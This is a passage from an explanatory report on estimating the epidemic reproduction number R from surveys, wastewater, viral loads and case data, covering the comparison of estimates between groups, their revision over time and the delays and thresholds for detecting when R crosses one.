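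By one estimate, the typical state detected 13% of infections from March to May 2020, and the national detection rate was between 24% and 35% from September to the end of the year. If the detection rate rose evenly from 13% to 30% over five months, R estimated from case counts would be less than 3% too high, assuming a five-day generation interval. If the same rise took two weeks, R would be about 35% too high.

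Antibody surveys have their own errors. In New York, CDC's estimates of the share of people with antibodies fell over time, although the share who have ever had the disease can't fall. Antibodies fade, and CDC used blood left over from medical tests, which may not represent the whole population. Chitwood and colleagues found that CovidEstim's estimates of past infections matched states' reported deaths more closely than CDC's did. This is weak evidence that CovidEstim was more accurate, because it uses those deaths as data.

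### Random-sample infection surveys

A survey that tests a random sample of people, with or without symptoms, avoids most of the problems that testing policy causes. The Office for National Statistics ran one in the United Kingdom, and McCabe, Danelian and colleagues (2024) used it to continue estimating R after the authorities had scaled down other surveillance (*Inferring community transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in the United Kingdom*).

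These surveys measure prevalence, the share of people who would test positive at a given time. Someone can test positive for days or weeks, so prevalence reflects infections from many earlier days. Eales and Riley (2023), in *Differences between the true reproduction number and the apparent reproduction number*, found that random surveys had fewer biases than other sources, but that the delay from infection to a positive result had about the same mean and spread as in mass testing. Testing participants more often, or counting only stronger positive results, would reduce both the mean and the spread.

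Random surveys also need large samples. If 1% of people are infected, a weekly sample of 100,000 finds about 1,000 infections. Comparing two such samples gives R to within about 6%, assuming steady growth and a five-day generation interval. If only 0.1% are infected, the margin is about 20%, too wide to tell an R of 0.9 from an R of 1.1.

People who agree to take part in a survey may also differ from those who don't. In *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys*, Irons and Raftery (2021) left a Connecticut antibody survey out of their model because only 7.8% of the people invited had responded. The survey estimated that 4.0% of people had antibodies, while their model estimated that 8.9% had recovered from the disease.

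Their model used random surveys in Indiana and Ohio to estimate an infection fatality rate of about 0.8% in both states. By 1 May 2020, there had been about 15 infections in Indiana for every confirmed case. By March 2021, the cumulative ratio had fallen to 2.3. For states without such surveys, it used the relationship between testing and ascertainment in Indiana and Ohio.

Irons and Raftery estimated that about 50 million Americans had caught COVID-19 by the end of 2020. CovidEstim's estimate was 28% of the population, or over 90 million. This difference matters for judging immunity, but the two models would give the same R if their infection estimates differed by the same factor throughout the epidemic.

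Researchers can also use a random survey to correct ordinary test results. *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* did this with REACT, a random survey in the United Kingdom. The method estimates how much more likely infected people are to take a test than uninfected people, and uses this to correct the results of the much larger number of ordinary tests in each local area. The resulting local estimates of R gave an indication of how case numbers would change over the next one to two weeks.

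### Wastewater

Infected people shed viral genetic material into sewers whether or not they get tested. In *Real-time estimation of pathogen transmission dynamics from wastewater*, Lison, McLeod and colleagues (2026) used this material to track COVID-19, influenza A and RSV in Switzerland. They analysed 6,352 samples taken from up to 14 treatment plants between November 2022 and May 2025.

Their model, EpiSewer, generates infections from R with the renewal equation, as EpiNow2 does. It then works forwards to the measurements:

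1. A shedding profile spreads the virus from each infection over the following days.
2. Dividing the total amount of virus by that day's flow of wastewater gives the expected concentration.
3. The measurements vary around this concentration, with allowance for occasional extreme values and for samples in which the laboratory misses the virus.

The second step matters because rain dilutes the virus. When the researchers assumed a constant flow, the model underestimated the 2023/24 COVID-19 wave in Zurich and overestimated the one in Lugano. The third step was especially important for influenza A, for which 46% to 83% of measurements before the end of 2023 were zero, depending on the plant.

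For three plants in 2023/24, they compared the estimates for each week with those made at the end of the season.

| | COVID-19 | Influenza A | RSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest R during the season | 1.14–1.19 | 1.20–1.31 | 1.41–1.47 |
| Mean error in R, same week | 0.06–0.09 | 0.05–0.08 | 0.11–0.14 |
| Mean error in R, three weeks later | under 0.04 | under 0.04 | under 0.04 |
| 95% intervals that contained the later estimate, same week | 97–100% | 88–100% | 87–96% |

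For COVID-19, the same-week errors are about half the difference between the highest R and one. Lison and colleagues warn that the central estimates reliably showed changes in transmission only after two to three weeks. Because the true R is unknown, comparing the early estimates with later ones can't reveal errors that affect both, such as a wrong shedding profile.

EpiSewer can estimate R without data on how much virus an infected person sheds, because a constant amount cancels out, just as a constant ascertainment rate does. But if a new variant makes people shed twice as much, the estimate of R will be too high while that variant takes over. Tourists arriving or leaving can also distort the estimate. Sampling three days a week gave nearly the same results as sampling five, but with one sample a week, estimates for influenza A and RSV at the start of the season depended on which weekday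 was sampled.

In small communities, chance has a larger effect on how many people each person infects. Goldstein, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *The Signal is Not Flushed Away*, developed a model that allows for this and used it to estimate changes in R on several college campuses. In simulations, the model had advantages over a version that left chance out.

### Viral loads

Laboratories can also estimate how much virus each positive sample contains. For many respiratory infections, this viral load peaks within days and then declines more slowly. When an epidemic is growing, a larger share of the people who test positive were infected recently, so high loads are more common.

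Suppose people test positive for two weeks and have a high viral load only in the first week. In a steady epidemic, half of the infected people in a random sample have a high load. If new infections double every week, two-thirds do, and if they halve every week, one-third do. An analyst can therefore estimate the growth rate from samples taken on a single day and use the generation interval to convert it into R. The number of tests affects only the precision of the estimate.

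Estimating epidemic growth from viral loads assumes that the chance of being tested doesn't depend on how long ago someone was infected. If people get tested when symptoms begin, most will be at a similar stage of infection whether the epidemic is growing or shrinking. A new variant, vaccination or a different laboratory method can also change the measured viral loads.

### What disagreement between sources can reveal

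In *Exploring surveillance data biases when estimating the reproduction number*, Sherratt, Abbott and colleagues compared estimates of R from positive tests, hospital admissions and deaths in England between March and August 2020. They ran EpiNow2 separately on each source for the whole country and seven regions. They assumed average delays of about 10 days from infection to a positive test or admission, and about 20 days to death.

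After the first peak, admissions generally gave the earliest date on which R fell below one, and cases gave the latest. The largest gap was in the North East and Yorkshire, where admissions gave 1 April and cases gave 22 April. The 90% interval for the case-based date ran from 1 to 25 April, so the real gap could be much smaller.

On 23 May, R for England was 0.83 whether estimated from cases or from deaths. Over the next 78 days, R estimated from cases was on average 14% higher than R estimated from deaths. With the assumed generation interval, this gap implies that cases rose more than tenfold relative to deaths. Community testing had expanded since early May, but the people testing positive had also become younger, with under-50s rising from 24% of cases in late March to 77% in late August.

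When the ages of infected people change, estimates of R from cases and from deaths can differ because each is right about a different group. Suppose 800 younger people infect 960 others of their own age, while 200 older people infect 160. R is 1.12 overall, but R estimated from deaths is about 0.8 because most deaths are among older people. A government that looked only at deaths would miss the growth among younger people.

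In the South East, R estimated from deaths rose slightly between mid-April and early May, from 0.82 to 0.88. R estimated from admissions also rose, while R estimated from cases fell. Deaths in care homes peaked in late April, about two weeks after deaths overall. The rise in R was small compared with the margin of error, but Sherratt and colleagues concluded that comparing the sources could have given an early warning of the care home outbreaks.

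The table lists possible explanations when R rises according to some sources but not others.

| R from cases | R from wastewater | R from admissions | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | Steady | More testing |
| Rises | Rises | Steady | Spread among younger people, or a milder variant |
| Steady | Rises | Rises | A shortage of tests, or more people testing at home |
| Steady | Steady | Rises | Outbreaks among frail people, for example in care homes |
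| Steady | Rises | Steady | Visitors, or a variant that makes people shed more virus |

An analyst should first check that the assumed delays are right. Sherratt and colleagues used the same constant delay for positive tests and admissions, so faster testing could have caused some of the differences. Sources also sometimes agree. *Estimates of regional infectivity of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom* found that cases and deaths gave similar values of R after the first peak.

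### Combining sources with different delays

Averaging the separate estimates can give a precise but wrong answer. Suppose the estimate of R is 1.28 from cases, with a standard error of 0.02, and 1.00 from deaths, with a standard error of 0.08. The usual average weights each estimate by one over its squared standard error, which gives 1.26 with a standard error of 0.02. If the true R is 1 and increased testing has inflated the estimate from cases, the average is nearly as wrong as the estimate from cases, which gets most of the weight because cases far outnumber deaths. Sherratt and colleagues recommend showing the estimates side by side instead.

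A joint model such as CovidEstim estimates a single history of infections from multiple data sources, each with its own delay. Infections on 1 March might appear in the case counts around 11 March and in the death counts around 25 March, and the estimated history must fit both. If the model also lets the ascertainment rate for cases vary, it can attribute a rise in cases without a later rise in deaths to increased testing.

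This correction works only once the slower data arrive. With the delays in CovidEstim, a death enters the data about 24 days after infection on average. For the latest three weeks, there is little data to distinguish a change in testing from a change in infections, so the model relies on the assumption that the ascertainment rate changes smoothly. If testing suddenly expanded last week, the current estimate of R could still be too high. Goldstein, Wakefield and Minin suggest adding faster sources such as wastewater data, which could help models estimate a changing ascertainment rate in real time.

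## Checking real-time estimates against later data

Analysts can't observe R directly, even in hindsight, so they can't check their estimates the way they would check a forecast of hospital admissions, by counting the patients a few weeks later. One indirect check is to save each estimate when it comes out and compare it with the same method's estimate for the same date once the data have stopped changing.

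### Comparing first and settled estimates

Suppose an analyst publishes an estimate of R every week for the date seven days earlier, then estimates R for the same dates again ten weeks later.

| Date | First estimate (95% interval) | Settled estimate | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | 0.94 (0.86–1.02) | 1.03 | +0.09 |
| 8 October | 1.02 (0.94–1.10) | 1.12 | +0.10 |
| 15 October | 1.10 (1.02–1.18) | 1.16 | +0.06 |
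| 22 October | 1.12 (1.04–1.20) | 1.08 | −0.04 |
| 29 October | 1.05 (0.97–1.13) | 0.96 | −0.09 |

The average revision is 0.08 ignoring signs, which measures the typical error. The signed average is only +0.02, because the downward revisions while R was falling cancel about half of the upward ones while it was rising. A large signed average would point to a consistent bias, such as late reports that the method doesn't correct for. The first interval contains the settled estimate in only two weeks out of five, so the intervals are much too narrow.

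On 1 and 29 October, the first estimate was on the wrong side of one. The error on 1 October hardly matters, because the settled estimate is only 1.03. For this reason, Brockhaus, Wolffram and colleagues (2023) made a second count in *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?*, which included only cases where an estimate moved from below 0.97 to above 1.03, or the reverse. By that rule, the analyst made one wrong call, on 29 October.

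A real evaluation needs far more than five dates, covering both growth and decline. It should also group estimates by how recent a date they describe and score each group separately, because an estimate for yesterday is usually much less accurate than one for two weeks ago. Wrong calls about whether the epidemic is growing cluster around turning points, where R crosses one, so a low error rate over a whole year may only mean that R was rarely near one.

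Estimates change because health services add or correct reports, and because later reports reveal more about earlier infections. Plank, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, separated these two effects for COVID-19 cases in the winter of 2025. They reran their model on the final counts, but only up to the last day available for the original estimate. If this rerun gave 1.00 for 1 October in the example, corrected counts would explain 0.06 of the revision and later data the other 0.03. A better nowcast could reduce the revision due to corrected counts, but only waiting for more data can remove the revision due to later reports.

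Some corrections arrive very late. In November 2021, the Epidemiology Modelling Review Group warned in its *EMRG Consensus Statement 2021.11.03* that past British estimates of R might still change because a laboratory had given incorrect negative test results.

### Why a stable estimate can still be wrong

If the first and settled estimates differ by more than their uncertainty intervals allow, at least one of them is wrong. But both can be wrong in the same way and still agree. A method that always gave an R of 1 would never need revising, whatever the true R was. In the earlier example where testing expanded by 5% a day, the estimate would be 1.28 both at the time and ten weeks later, although the true R was 1. A wrong generation interval also affects both estimates.

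Agreement with someone else's estimate has the same weakness. *Fitting the reproduction number from UK coronavirus case data* describes a simple method whose results matched the official British values published 16 days later. The paper calls this "validation by appeal to authority" and acknowledges that the simple and official models could be "similarly wrong".

Simulations avoid this problem because the analyst sets the true R. CDC tested its earlier method on simulated epidemics in which R changed every week, with delays added to the counts. But a simulation tests a method only against the problems its designers thought to include.

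Researchers can also use each estimate of R to forecast the next generation of infections, then compare the forecast with later counts. Milando and colleagues suggest this, though they knew of no published example and report that researchers have not agreed on a standard measure. A forecast can be accurate even when R is wrong, because an error in R can cancel an error in the generation interval. Suppose infections grow by 5% a day. With exponentially distributed intervals, R is 1.2 if the mean interval is 4 days and 1.5 if it is 10 days, but both pairs of values forecast the same 5% growth.

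Independent data provide a stronger check. McCabe and colleagues estimated R from Britain's random-sample infection survey. Their estimates explained up to 77% of the variation in the official estimates and led most of them by up to two weeks. The check was only partly independent because some of the models behind the official estimates also used survey data.

### Eight estimates for Germany

On 27 October 2020, Bavaria's governor, Markus Söder, cited an R of 0.57 for the state, and opposition politicians called for looser restrictions. On the same day, the Robert Koch Institute (RKI), Germany's public health agency, put Bavaria's R at 0.9. Söder's figure came from the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research, whose model implied a mean generation interval of 10.3 days, while RKI assumed 4 days. In a steadily shrinking epidemic, changing the interval from 4 to 10.3 days would lower an R of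 0.9 to about 0.75, which explains only about half the gap.

Brockhaus and colleagues compared RKI and HZI with six other groups that regularly published estimates for Germany. They checked the estimates each group published between October 2020 and July 2021 against those it made 70 days after the date in question. The last column of the table gives the share of the original 95% intervals that contained the later estimate.

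| Group | Window or smoothing | Mean generation interval, days | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RKI | 7-day window, after nowcasting | 4.0 | Nearly complete from 9 days back, lower for recent dates |
| ETH Zurich | 3-day window, after smoothing and deconvolution | 4.8 | 40–75% |
| Technical University of Ilmenau | 1-day window | 5.6 | Nearly complete from 14 days back, 0% at 8 days |
| Swiss Data Science Center | 4-day window, after smoothing | 4.8 | About 25%, and 10% for the latest dates |
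| epiforecasts (London) | Gaussian process, using EpiNow2 | 3.6 | Near 95%, except between about 4 and 14 days back |
| rtlive (Jülich) | Random walk | 4.7 | About 95% |
| globalrt | Random walk | 7.0 | 100% |
| HZI | 10-day window, then 7-day average | 10.3 | No intervals shown |

The Ilmenau method relied on a single day's count and did not correct for late reports. Its estimates for eight days before publication later changed by an average of 0.31. RKI did correct for late reports, but its recent estimates still tended to rise afterwards, so the correction was probably too weak. The Swiss Data Science Center used EpiEstim's standard intervals, which left out the uncertainty from smoothing the counts beforehand. ETH Zurich's coverage improved considerably after the group widened its intervals in January 2021 to include more sources of error.

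rtlive and globalrt had high coverage because their intervals were very wide. The intervals almost always included one, so they rarely showed whether the epidemic was growing. For recent dates, more than a third of rtlive's central estimates later moved to the other side of one. Ignoring small moves around one roughly halved the rates of such reversals.

HZI's estimates hardly changed after publication, because each one averaged about 16 days of data and a few corrected counts made little difference. Yet they were among the furthest from the other groups' results. The disagreement illustrates that stability is weak evidence of accuracy, although it doesn't prove that HZI was wrong.

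To find out why the groups disagreed, Brockhaus and colleagues re-estimated R for April 2020 to June 2021 from the data available on 10 July 2021. With each group's own settings, two methods differed by 0.15 on average, which is large given that most estimates were between 0.75 and 1.25. The average difference between two methods ranged from 0.03 to 0.32, and was largest between Ilmenau and HZI.

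The average difference between any two methods fell to between 0.01 and 0.07 once all the methods used the same data source, window length and generation interval where possible, and the estimates were shifted in time to account for different assumptions about delays. Changing the window or the generation interval had a larger effect than changing the statistical method. For instance, a window that isn't a multiple of seven days makes the estimate of R rise and fall with the weekly reporting cycle unless the analyst removes the cycle first. Data source and preprocessing mattered less for the level of R, although they affected how smooth the curves were.

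Shifting the estimates in time also clearly improved the agreement, but Brockhaus and colleagues chose the shifts that made the curves match best, so some of the improvement came from that choice. The comparison was also retrospective, and estimates for the latest days may disagree for different reasons. All eight methods relied mainly on national case counts, so a change in testing could have skewed most of their estimates at once.

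The interval widths still differed after all these adjustments. Replacing EpiEstim's Poisson distribution with a negative binomial made its intervals about as wide as globalrt's.

### How agencies publish R

Britain published a single range that combined several models. Manley, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R*, describe the weekly procedure:

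1. Each group submitted a central estimate and a measure of uncertainty.
2. Modellers discussed the results and excluded a model only if it had a clear error or behaved in a way that epidemiology couldn't explain.
3. A statistical model calculated an average with a 90% interval, giving every model equal weight.
4. The team rounded the ends of the interval outwards to one decimal place.

Suppose 12 equally precise models produce estimates of R with an average of 1.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The 90% interval for the average is about 0.97 to 1.07, which becomes 0.9 to 1.1 when its ends are rounded outward to one decimal place. The interval describes uncertainty about the models' average, so it doesn't cover an error that they all share. Pellis and colleagues explain that the method treated the models as independent expert opinions, but many of the models used the same data.

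The average could also hide a disagreement about whether the epidemic was growing or shrinking. In September 2021, models using case data estimated R at between 0.98 and 1.15, while those using hospital data estimated it at between 0.80 and 0.93. Schools had just reopened, and hospital data can miss spread among younger people.

Because estimates for the latest days were unreliable, from March 2021 the British team used each model's estimate for a date two weeks earlier. This made the published range more reliable, but readers could easily mistake it for a current figure. One August, for the first time since early May, the range for England did not go above one. The statistician Kevin McConway pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to latest R number and growth rate estimates* that the range described transmission in late July.

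Comparing R ranges from different months was also risky. UKHSA's *2022 08 17 EMRG Consensus Statement* (2022) put R for England at 0.7 to 0.9 but warned that modellers had adjusted their models when testing rules changed.

UKHSA stopped publishing the range in December 2022, and the eight German series had all ended by mid-2023. British surveillance reports now describe trends in words. In January 2026, UKHSA's *National flu and COVID-19 surveillance report* (2026) reported "mixed trends" for influenza, with fewer emergency visits for flu-like illness but more confirmed incidents of respiratory infection. Such labels don't depend on a generation interval, but they lag behind infections because they describe people who are already ill. New Zealand's 2025 winter programme gave health officials weekly growth rates and 28-day forecasts.

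CDC still estimates R every week and publishes the probability of growth as one of five categories, from "growing" to "declining". Categories are easier for the public to understand, but a small revision can change an area's category. If a revision raises the probability that R exceeds one from 74% to 76%, the area moves from "not changing" to "likely growing". On 27 January 2026, infections were growing or likely growing in 11 states, declining or likely declining in 11 and "not changing" in 27, according to The Sick Times' *National COVID-19 trends, February 3* (2026).

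In June 2026, CDC replaced EpiNow2 with a faster model that also covers local areas. The model estimates the visits missing from the latest emergency visit counts, forecasts visits for the next two weeks, and shifts the series back by the average delay from infection to visit. For COVID-19 this delay is about eight days, so today's estimated infections come from a forecast of visits eight days from now. Today's estimate is therefore mostly a projection of the recent trend.

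For areas with few patients, the model also uses data from neighbouring areas, giving more weight to those that many commuters travel to or from. A rise in visits in a city can then increase the estimate for a nearby town before visits rise there. The higher estimate is a false alarm unless the disease spreads to the town, in which case it gives an early warning.

CDC withholds an estimate if more than 20% of days in the past eight weeks had no visits for the disease, if reporting has been disrupted, or if the model fails its reliability checks. It evaluates the model by comparing predicted visits with final counts. In the 2024/25 season, the new model predicted visits a week ahead at least as well as EpiNow2. Comparing predictions with final counts tests the nowcast and forecast, but not the generation interval.

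An outsider could use CDC's archive of past estimates to check whether the categories are reliable. If they are, between 75% and 90% of the areas labelled "likely growing" should later turn out to have had an R above one.

### A checklist for published estimates

Most of these checks require only a description of the method and an archive of past estimates.

| Check | Fault it can detect |
|---|---|
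| Find the infection date that the estimate describes | An old estimate that looks current |
| Find out how the analysts worked back from reports to infections | Changes in R dated too late, as in Austria's official estimates, which treated case reports as infections |
| Look up the window length and the date within the window that the estimate refers to | Slow reactions to change, or weekly cycles |
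| Compare the generation interval with recent studies of the current variant | R too far from one if the interval is too long, or too close if it is too short |
| See whether estimates for recent dates usually move in the same direction later | A poor correction for late reports |
| Count how often past intervals contained the settled estimate, and see whether intervals widen towards the present | Intervals that leave out important uncertainty |
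| Count wrong calls around past turning points | An unreliable signal of growth or decline |
| Compare R from another type of data, and look for changes in testing or medical care | A change in ascertainment, which the method's own later estimates can't reveal |
| Look at the separate models behind a combined range | Disagreement hidden by averaging |
| Look for notes about outages and withheld estimates | A reporting failure that looks like a fall in infections |

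## How long it takes to detect that R has crossed one

Even if every infection entered the data on the day it happened, analysts would need time to tell a change in R from chance variation. Parag and Donnelly worked out how much, distinguishing resurgence, when R rises above one, from control, when R falls below one. Reporting delays add to the limits they found.

### How many infections it takes

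Apart from terms that don't involve R, the logarithm of the probability that EpiEstim gives to the counts in a window is

I_W × ln R − Λ_W × R

The more sharply this curve bends at its peak, the more precisely the counts determine R. Differentiating it twice gives a bend of I_W/R², leaving out the minus sign. The expected number of infections is R × Λ_W, so the expected bend is

Λ_W/R

Statisticians call this the Fisher information about R. Its reciprocal, R/Λ_W, is the smallest variance that any unbiased estimate from these counts can have, so reducing the variance further requires more data or stronger assumptions. If R is 1.1 and Λ_W is 100, the minimum standard deviation is √(1.1/100), or about 0.105, the same as in the earlier EpiEstim example.

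An analyst who wants to be 95% sure that R is above one needs an estimate about 1.645 standard deviations above one. If the estimate is exactly at its expected value, this requires R − 1 = 1.645 × √(R/Λ_W), so

Λ_W = 2.71 × R/(R − 1)²

That is about 80 if R is 1.2 and about 300 if R is 1.1. The table also shows how long a town takes to reach these totals if its total infectiousness is 10 a day, which is roughly its number of daily infections when R is near one.

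| True R | Λ_W needed | Days needed in the town |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 54 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 244 | 24 |
| 1.05 | 1,137 | 114 |
| 1.1 | 298 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 81 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 2 |

In a country with 1,000 infections a day, one day would be enough for every row except 1.05, which would take slightly longer. These figures are optimistic. Half of all estimates fall below their expected value, so an analyst who wants a 95% chance of detecting the rise needs about four times as many infections. If superspreading triples the variance of the counts, that number triples too.

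### The probability that R exceeds one

The gamma posterior gives the probability that R is above one. With EpiEstim's default prior, this probability equals the chance that a Poisson count with a mean of Λ_W + 0.2 is no higher than I_W. It is about 85% for 110 infections and a total infectiousness of 100, and about 70% for 22 infections and a total infectiousness of 20. Dividing infections by total infectiousness gives an R of 1.1 in both cases, but CDC would call the first epidemic "likely growing" and the second "not changing". With 1,100 infections and a total infectiousness of 1,000, the probability is 99.9%.

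National data can therefore show that R is above one even when it is only slightly above. In August 2025, the CDC estimated R for COVID-19 in the United States at 1.09 and the probability of growth at 99.85%, according to *COVID cases rising in most states* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### Why a rise takes longer to detect than a fall

Parag and Donnelly simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of five diseases, with perfect reporting and a known generation interval. R rose or fell through one, sometimes gradually and sometimes steeply. They ran EpiFilter on each epidemic to get filtered estimates, which use only the data available at the time, and smoothed estimates, which also use later data. For both, they noted when the probability of growth or decline first passed 50% and 95%. At each threshold, the delay in detecting the change in real time is the gap between the filtered and smoothed dates.

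Detecting resurgence took on the order of one mean generation interval, at least 5–10 times as long as detecting control. EpiFilter's prior favours values of R above one, so a more neutral prior would have made resurgence even slower to detect. The prior could also cause false alarms. In some Ebola simulations, the estimated probability of growth began to rise before R did, because there were too few cases to outweigh the prior.

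A rise in R above one usually takes longer to detect than a fall below one, mainly because resurgence usually follows a decline, when infections are few, while governments usually impose restrictions when infections are many. In the town described above, detecting a rise to 1.2 takes about eight days, while in the country, detecting a fall to 0.8 takes less than two hours' worth of infections. With equal numbers of infections, detecting the rise would take only about 1.5 times as long as detecting the fall, because the data provide slightly less information about R when R is high.

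A fall in R can also be slow to detect if the outbreak is small. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) reconstructed who infected whom in an outbreak where R fell below one around 28 May, when health workers began diagnosing cases faster. It needed data up to 11 June to establish that recent patients were infecting fewer than one other person each. That was about one serial interval after the fall, and two to three days before a seven-day estimate of R dropped below one. Any cohort estimate of R depends on later cases, so this one could hardly have come sooner.

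Conversely, a rise in R is easy to detect if infections are already common and the rise affects most of them. In Qatar, the arrival of the Alpha variant caused a large, sustained increase in R that analysts noticed at once, before genome sequencing confirmed the variant (*Characterizing the effective reproduction number during the COVID-19 pandemic*). A second clue was that a growing number of PCR tests failed to detect one of the virus's genes, which is typical of Alpha.

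### Growth hidden in an average

High case numbers don't help detect the change if transmission rises in only one part of the population. The overall R is an average of each group's R, weighted by the group's share of total infectiousness. Suppose R is 0.8 in a group with 900 infections and 1.5 in a group with 100, and the groups don't infect each other. The table shows both groups over four generations.

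| Generation | Infections in the large group | Infections in the small group | Total | Overall R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | – |
| 1 | 720 | 150 | 870 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 576 | 225 | 801 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 461 | 338 | 798 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 369 | 506 | 875 | 1.10 |

The overall R passes one in the fourth generation, when infections in the small group have already increased fivefold. An analyst with separate counts would have detected the growth in the first generation, because 150 infections from a total infectiousness of 100 are far more than chance would explain. An analyst with only the totals would have been falsely reassured by an estimate of 0.87 that looked precise.

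Watching every group separately makes false alarms more likely. If 20 districts all have an R of one and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Parag and Obolski (2023), in *Risk averse reproduction numbers improve resurgence detection*, propose a compromise called E, which is the sum of the groups' squared reproduction numbers divided by the sum of their reproduction numbers. In the example, E is (0.64 + 2.25)/2.3, or 1.26, so it gives a warning in the first generation.

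They tested E on COVID-19 data from six places. In 20 Israeli cities in June 2021, the central estimate of E rose above one 12 days before R's did. When they required 95% certainty, the lead shrank to two days. In New York, Illinois and New Zealand, E was above one with 95% certainty at some point in the two weeks they examined, but R never was. In Britain, where local epidemics rose and fell together, E had no advantage.

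All these periods were chosen because infections later rose, so the test can't measure how often E gives false alarms. Random errors in the estimates of R push E upwards. If two districts both have an R of one but the estimates are 0.8 and 1.2, E is 1.04. E also doesn't account for the size of each group, so a village counts as much as a city. The village's estimate is less certain, which widens the interval for E. E is also slower than R to show that an epidemic is under control.

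Parag, Santillana and colleagues (2026), in *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability*, found that the regional R for Veneto, Italy, could hide growth in individual provinces. Around 30 August 2020, the regional R was about one, while infections were falling in the province that had the most but rising in most of the others. In mid-September, growth in some provinces cancelled out decline in others of similar size. By 30 November, R was again about one, but infections were steady in all seven provinces. The highest provincial R was no better a guide, because it indicated growth throughout the late summer regardless of what was happening in the other provinces. Distinguishing these situations required data broken down by province, and analysts often don't know in advance which groups to separate.

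### Adding up the delay for COVID-19

New Mexico's data from 2024 can be used to estimate the delay from a change in transmission to a published warning. *Detection of Real-Time Changes in Direction of COVID-19 Transmission* (Richard, Susswein and colleagues, 2024) reports 141 emergency visits for COVID-19 in a week in early May, about 20 a day, and 489 in a week near the late-summer peak, about 70 a day. CDC published its estimates on Fridays, using data up to the Tuesday before.

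The table compares a rise in R to 1.2 in May with a fall to 0.8 near the peak. Only some infections lead to a visit, so the time needed to collect enough data depends on the number of visits, not infections.

| Step | Rise to 1.2, days | Fall to 0.8, days |
|---|---|---|
| Infection to emergency visit | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Visit to health department | 2 | 2 |
| Collecting enough visits | 4 | 1 |
| Waiting for the next Tuesday, on average | 3 | 3 |
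| Tuesday to Friday | 3 | 3 |
| Total | about 20 | about 17 |

Collecting enough visits takes about five times as long for the rise as for the fall (4.1 days against 0.8 before rounding), in line with Parag and Donnelly's simulations. But the total delay is only about a fifth longer, because the other steps take the same time in both cases. For a rise to 1.1, collecting enough visits would take 15 days and the total delay would be about 31 days.

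With the CDC's generation interval, daily infections would increase almost fourfold in 20 days at an R of 1.2, and almost threefold in 31 days at an R of 1.1. A slower rise takes longer to detect, but infections increase less in that time.

The real delays are probably longer, because the table leaves out variation in how long people take to go to hospital. Hospital visits after a rise in R still include many people infected before the rise.

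New Mexico's experience shows how much a nowcast can help. On 10 May, the health department had received reports of 99 visits for the past week, compared with 130 reported a week earlier for the week before. Visits seemed to have fallen by a quarter, but only 70% of the latest week's visits had been reported. CDC already classed the state as "growing", and a summer wave followed. In September, CDC changed the category to "declining" only when reported visits were also falling, so the category gave early notice of the rise but not of the fall. The simulations would suggest the opposite, but a single wave in one state is weak evidence, and nobody knows when R actually crossed one.

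Incomplete reporting can also make rises harder to detect than falls, because in a growing epidemic more of the information about R is in the latest days, where the data are least complete. *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data* (Parag, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula for this information by multiplying each day's total infectiousness by the ascertainment rate and by the share of reports that have arrived. For example, if 90% of reports have arrived for the oldest of three periods, 50% for the middle one and 10% for the latest, then 39% of the information is available when total infectiousness grew from 100 to 150 to 225, and 61% is available when it shrank from 225 to 150 to 100. In the paper's COVID-19 simulations, the share available during growth was about a third of the share available during decline.

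The same paper covers alarms based on the number of reported cases, where the asymmetry is partly misleading. Suppose infections grow or shrink by 5% a day, 38% of them are reported, and reports arrive 10.8 days after infection. When infections are rising, reports reach 1,000 a day about 30 days after infections do. When infections are falling, reports drop below 1,000 a day about nine days before infections do. The error is smaller on the way down, but it could lead a government to lift restrictions too early. If the government knew that 38% of infections were reported, it could set the alarm at 380 reports a day, and the signal would be 10.8 days late in both directions.

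### Choosing an alarm threshold

A health department that waits for 95% certainty will have few false alarms but will often be late. Parag, Lambert and colleagues show how to choose the threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let F be the extra cost of acting when there was no need to, and M the extra cost of failing to act when it was necessary. The expected total cost is lowest if the department acts once the probability of growth reaches

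F/(F + M)

The threshold is 20% if failing to call in extra hospital staff would be four times as bad as calling them in needlessly, and 75% if closing schools needlessly would be three times as bad as closing them too late. Someone who acted only when CDC's category was "growing", which requires a probability above 90%, would be treating a false alarm as at least nine times as bad as a missed rise.

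The next table shows how different thresholds would perform in an area with a total infectiousness of 80 a week, with EpiEstim's default prior and assuming perfect reporting.

| Alarm when the probability of growth reaches | Chance of an alarm in a week if R is 0.9 | Chance of an alarm in a week if R is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 96% |
| 75% | 6% | 86% |
| 90% | 1% | 67% |
| 95% | under 1% | 55% |

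A department that watched 20 such areas, all with an R of 0.9, would have a false alarm about once a week with the 75% threshold and about once a month with the 90% threshold. If R then rose to 1.2 in one area, the 75% threshold would be more likely than the 90% threshold to detect the rise in the first week, but more than half of that week's alarms would still be false on average. The stated probability of 75% is too high here because the default prior, with its mean of 5, does not reflect how rarely R rises above one in these areas. A cost-based threshold works properly only with realistic probabilities.

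*Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence* (2020) trained an algorithm on simulated diseases, half of which were emerging, and chose the threshold that misclassified the fewest. This choice treats a false alarm and a missed outbreak as equally bad, and assumes that emerging diseases are as common as non-emerging ones.

That algorithm is meant to give a warning before R reaches one. As R approaches one from below, chance flare-ups take longer to die out, so case counts should fluctuate more widely and more slowly. But in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022) looked for these signs in European countries and found that the indicators had generally fallen, rather than risen, before the second wave. They attribute this to conditions changing again before the first wave had fully died down.

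### The case for acting early

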